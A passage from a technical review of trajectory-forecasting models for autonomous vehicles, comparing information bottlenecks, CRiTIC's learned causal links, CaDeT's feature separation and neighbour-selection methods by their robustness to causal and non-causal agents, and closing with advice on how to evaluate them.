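With the bottleneck, LAformer seems to have learned to predict without using neighbours. Its average negative log-likelihood is 35.7 when neighbours are present and 34.0 when they are absent, so its forecasts score better without them. In the original model, neighbours improved the score from 38.5 to 36.9. The bottleneck also cut LAformer's sensitivity to noise in the input tracks by about two-thirds, but this is not necessarily a success, because a model that relies less on neighbours will also be less affected by noise in their tracks.

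### When lower sensitivity to causal agents is good

The removal tests with human labels show a similar overall reduction. The percentages are the average absolute change in minADE as a share of the original error.

| Model | Causal agents removed | Non-causal agents removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
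| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

The bottleneck weakened both responses by nearly the same proportion. For MTR, both reductions are smaller than the standard deviation across copies of the original model.

Jost and colleagues count the weaker response to causal agents as an improvement in robustness. It could equally mean that the forecaster now ignores cars it should react to, and the average absolute change would fall in either case.

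In an earlier invented example, removing a causal car made the forecast 1.2 m worse in 55 scenes and 0.8 m better in 45. The average absolute change was 1.02 m, and the average error rose by 0.30 m. Suppose new training corrects some of the wrong reactions to the car, so that removing it now improves the forecast by only 0.4 m in the 45 scenes, with the other 55 unchanged. The average absolute change falls to 0.84 m, while the rise in average error grows to 0.48 m. The forecaster has become less sensitive to the car but makes better use of it. If training had instead halved all the original changes in error, the average absolute change would be 0.51 m and the rise 0.15 m. A team should therefore measure how much the average error rises when causal agents are removed, as well as the average absolute change.

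The individual Shapley values give some evidence that MTR selects neighbours better with the bottleneck. The average value for causal agents that helped all five copies went from about −0.5 to −3, meaning that they improved the negative log-likelihood much more. The average harm from non-causal agents that harmed all five copies fell from more than 4 to less than 3.5. But the number of causal agents that helped did not increase, and which neighbours were useful still varied between separately trained copies. Jost and colleagues say that the bottleneck does not make models better at distinguishing causal agents from non-causal ones.

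### Learning who influences whom

Ahmadi and colleagues built a forecaster called CRiTIC that has to decide explicitly which agents are linked. It first encodes each agent separately, together with the nearby map. A second network, the causal discovery network, then estimates for every pair of agents how likely it is that one influences the other. The forecasting part, based on MTR, uses these estimates to control its attention:

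$$\text{output} = (\Phi \odot A)\,V + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi \odot (1 - A)\bigr)\,N$$

$\Phi$ contains the ordinary attention weights, $A$ contains the estimated links (each with a value between 0 and 1), $V$ contains the information from each agent, and $N$ is random noise. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries.

If the attention weight on a neighbour is 0.3 and its link is 0.1, its information enters with a weight of 0.03, and noise enters with a weight of 0.27 times $\alpha$. During training, attending to an unlinked neighbour therefore mostly adds noise and makes the forecast worse. When the model is in use, $\alpha$ is zero, so no noise is added.

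The network could avoid the noise by linking every agent to every other. A sparsity penalty discourages this by pulling the overall share of links towards a small preset value. In an additional training task, the network reconstructs hidden parts of some agents' encoded tracks using the agents linked to them. This task follows Granger's idea that a cause should help to predict what happens next.

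After training, a developer can set a threshold for how strong a link must be to count. The next table shows two settings for models trained to predict only the ego vehicle.

| Model | minADE | Average absolute change without non-causal agents | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of possible links | 0.362 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of possible links | 0.389 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

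Ahmadi and colleagues report an improvement in robustness of up to 54% without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the 54% comes from the version with 4% of the links, whose error is 15% higher than MTR's. CRiTIC does match MTR on Waymo's standard benchmark, with a test error of 0.603 m against 0.605 m, but that experiment used different targets. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, warning that a model with no links would appear completely robust. They advise against judging robustness without also reporting how much a model attends to other road users.

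Of these remedies, only CRiTIC was tested directly on whether it selects the right neighbours. Ahmadi and colleagues compared its estimated links with the human labels using the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a ranking places causal agents above non-causal ones. CRiTIC scored 0.373, or 0.348 without the reconstruction task. A random ranking would score about 0.13, the share of agents that labellers marked as causal. The network has therefore learned something about which neighbours matter, although it received no causal labels. It is less clear how much it has learned, because causal agents are closer to the ego vehicle on average, so a ranking by distance would also beat chance and would be the natural baseline.

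An ablation, which removes parts of a model to see what they contribute, suggests that the causal discovery network makes the model less sensitive to non-causal agents. Removing those agents changed the error by 23.6% without the network, compared with 15.4% for the full model. The full model's error was slightly higher, at 0.395 m compared with 0.385 m without the network. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test the effect of removing causal agents.

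CRiTIC's results on unfamiliar roads are modest. On the INTERACTION dataset, its average error was 0.19 m on the kinds of roads it had trained on and 0.39 m on others, compared with 0.14 m and 0.42 m for MTR. Ahmadi and colleagues highlight that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar roads is 29% smaller for CRiTIC, but most of that reduction comes from CRiTIC doing worse on familiar roads. On unfamiliar roads, its average error is 7% lower than MTR's and its final error is the same.

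### Separating features instead of agents

*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) divides the encoded scene into causal and spurious features. The network computes two sets of attention weights with opposite signs, so anything that gets a high weight in the causal set gets a low one in the spurious set. It then forecasts from the causal features alone.

To discourage the network from relying on the spurious features, training replaces their average and spread with random values typical of the variation between scenes, and computes a forecasting loss for each replacement. The objective adds a penalty for the variance of these losses:

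$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} + \lambda\,\text{Var}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}}\bigr)$$

If three replacements give losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the forecast depends on the replaced features and the penalty is positive. If all three give 1.0, the penalty is zero. However, the network itself classifies which features are causal, so a misleading pattern that helps throughout the training data can end up in the causal group, where the replacements never change it.

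In the ego-only Waymo test, removing non-causal agents changed CaDeT's error by 0.026 m on average, about 10% of its error of 0.253 m. CaDeT is as robust as CRiTIC with 4% of its links, but doesn't lose accuracy as CRiTIC does. The separation of features may not explain this robustness, because CaDeT also encodes the scene differently from MTR, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues do not report the Waymo removal test for a version without the separation. They also did not remove causal agents, so the test can't rule out that CaDeT is insensitive to neighbours in general.

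The ablation on Argoverse 2 measures only accuracy. Separating the features reduced minADE from 0.93 to 0.88 m, and adding the replacements reduced it to 0.71 m. When each replacement came from the same agent at another time, minADE was already 0.75 m. Much of the benefit may therefore come from handling variation over time rather than from choosing between neighbours.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also trained CaDeT on three of Argoverse 2's six cities and tested it on the other three. Its error in the new cities was 0.638 m, compared with 0.897 m for Forecast-MAE, another forecaster. Strangely, CaDeT's error was higher, at 0.713 m, when it trained and tested on all six cities. The two experiments used different test scenes, so comparing them doesn't show how much accuracy CaDeT loses in a new city.

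### Keeping only a few neighbours

A forecaster can also discard most neighbours before it makes a prediction. Urano, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025), in *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction*, added a small network that scores each neighbouring pedestrian and removes those below 0.5. A network normally can't learn such all-or-nothing choices by gradual adjustment, so during training they randomly kept or dropped each neighbour when computing a forecast, but used the probabilities behind those choices when updating the scoring network.

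On JRDB, a dataset of pedestrians recorded by a mobile robot, this reduced computation by 8.1% and raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.377. In one scene with 36 people, the network kept nine. Most of the 36 were apparently unnecessary for the forecast, but this doesn't show that the nine influenced the target.

When Urano and colleagues trained the scoring network on forecasting error alone, it gave every neighbour the maximum score and so removed none. They had to add a term that rewards differences between scores, which they acknowledge can conflict with accuracy. Forecasting error seems to be a weak signal for selecting neighbours, at least in this model.

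Urano and colleagues also removed one person at a time and kept the best forecast for each scene, which lowered the error to 0.314. However, choosing the best forecast requires knowing the true path, a weakness shared by Jost and colleagues' method of selecting helpful neighbours.

Other methods use different rules to select neighbours:

- *SRA* (2026) keeps the five neighbours with the highest scores. The score combines a learned measure of relevance with geometric features such as how close the two agents will come. It uses estimated future paths, so it can select two agents who are still far apart but heading for the same place.
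- *ART* (2026) ranks pedestrians by learned weight and keeps the smallest group that covers a set share of the total. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 and a share of 0.8, it keeps the first two.
- *SparScene* links vehicles through connected lanes and not by distance. A lorry on the far side of a barrier then drops out even if it is close, while a distant car on a conflicting lane stays in.

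*SRA* and *ART* rank neighbours relative to one another, so both would select some even when none matter, such as a few parked cars on an otherwise empty road. *SparScene*'s lane rule can leave a vehicle with no links to others, and a developer can check its choices on a map. But the rule depends on road users behaving as the lanes suggest, and a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars doesn't behave that way.

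### What to try first and how to check it

A team should start by training several copies of its existing forecaster and auditing them, because many of the gains above are no larger than the variation between training runs. The obvious first change is to drop static agents, which takes little code and no labels and improved accuracy more than the other ways of dropping agents that Roelofs and colleagues tested. The team should exempt stopped vehicles in the target's path and tune the drop rate, since higher rates did worse. If more training scenes are available, varied and interactive ones are likely to help more than additional straight driving.

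The information bottleneck would come next, because it fits into an existing network. Its gains will probably be small, and it would be worth dropping if removing neighbours then hurts the model's accuracy less than before, as happened with LAformer. Explicit links, as in CRiTIC, require larger changes and reduce accuracy somewhat at strict settings. They make sense when irrelevant neighbours still disturb the forecasts, or when engineers need to see and adjust which neighbours the model uses. Selecting a few neighbours is mainly useful for reducing computation in crowded scenes.

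The human labels are more useful for testing than for training. A team that wants causal supervision could train on simulated removals like those of Rahimi and colleagues, and keep the labelled recordings for the final test.

That check should compare the old and new forecasters on the same scenes and across several training runs. Removing non-causal agents should change the new forecaster's error less than the old one's. Removing the same number of causal agents, at similar distances, should raise its average error at least as much as it raises the old one's. In interactive scenes, the new forecaster's predictions should have lower error and collide with recorded paths less often.

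A control would make the result more convincing. The team could train the old forecaster while randomly dropping all kinds of agents, increasing the drop rate until it responds as weakly to non-causal agents as the new one does. If losing the causal agents worsens the new forecaster's predictions more than the control's, the remedy has made the forecaster better at selecting neighbours, not just less reliant on all of them.
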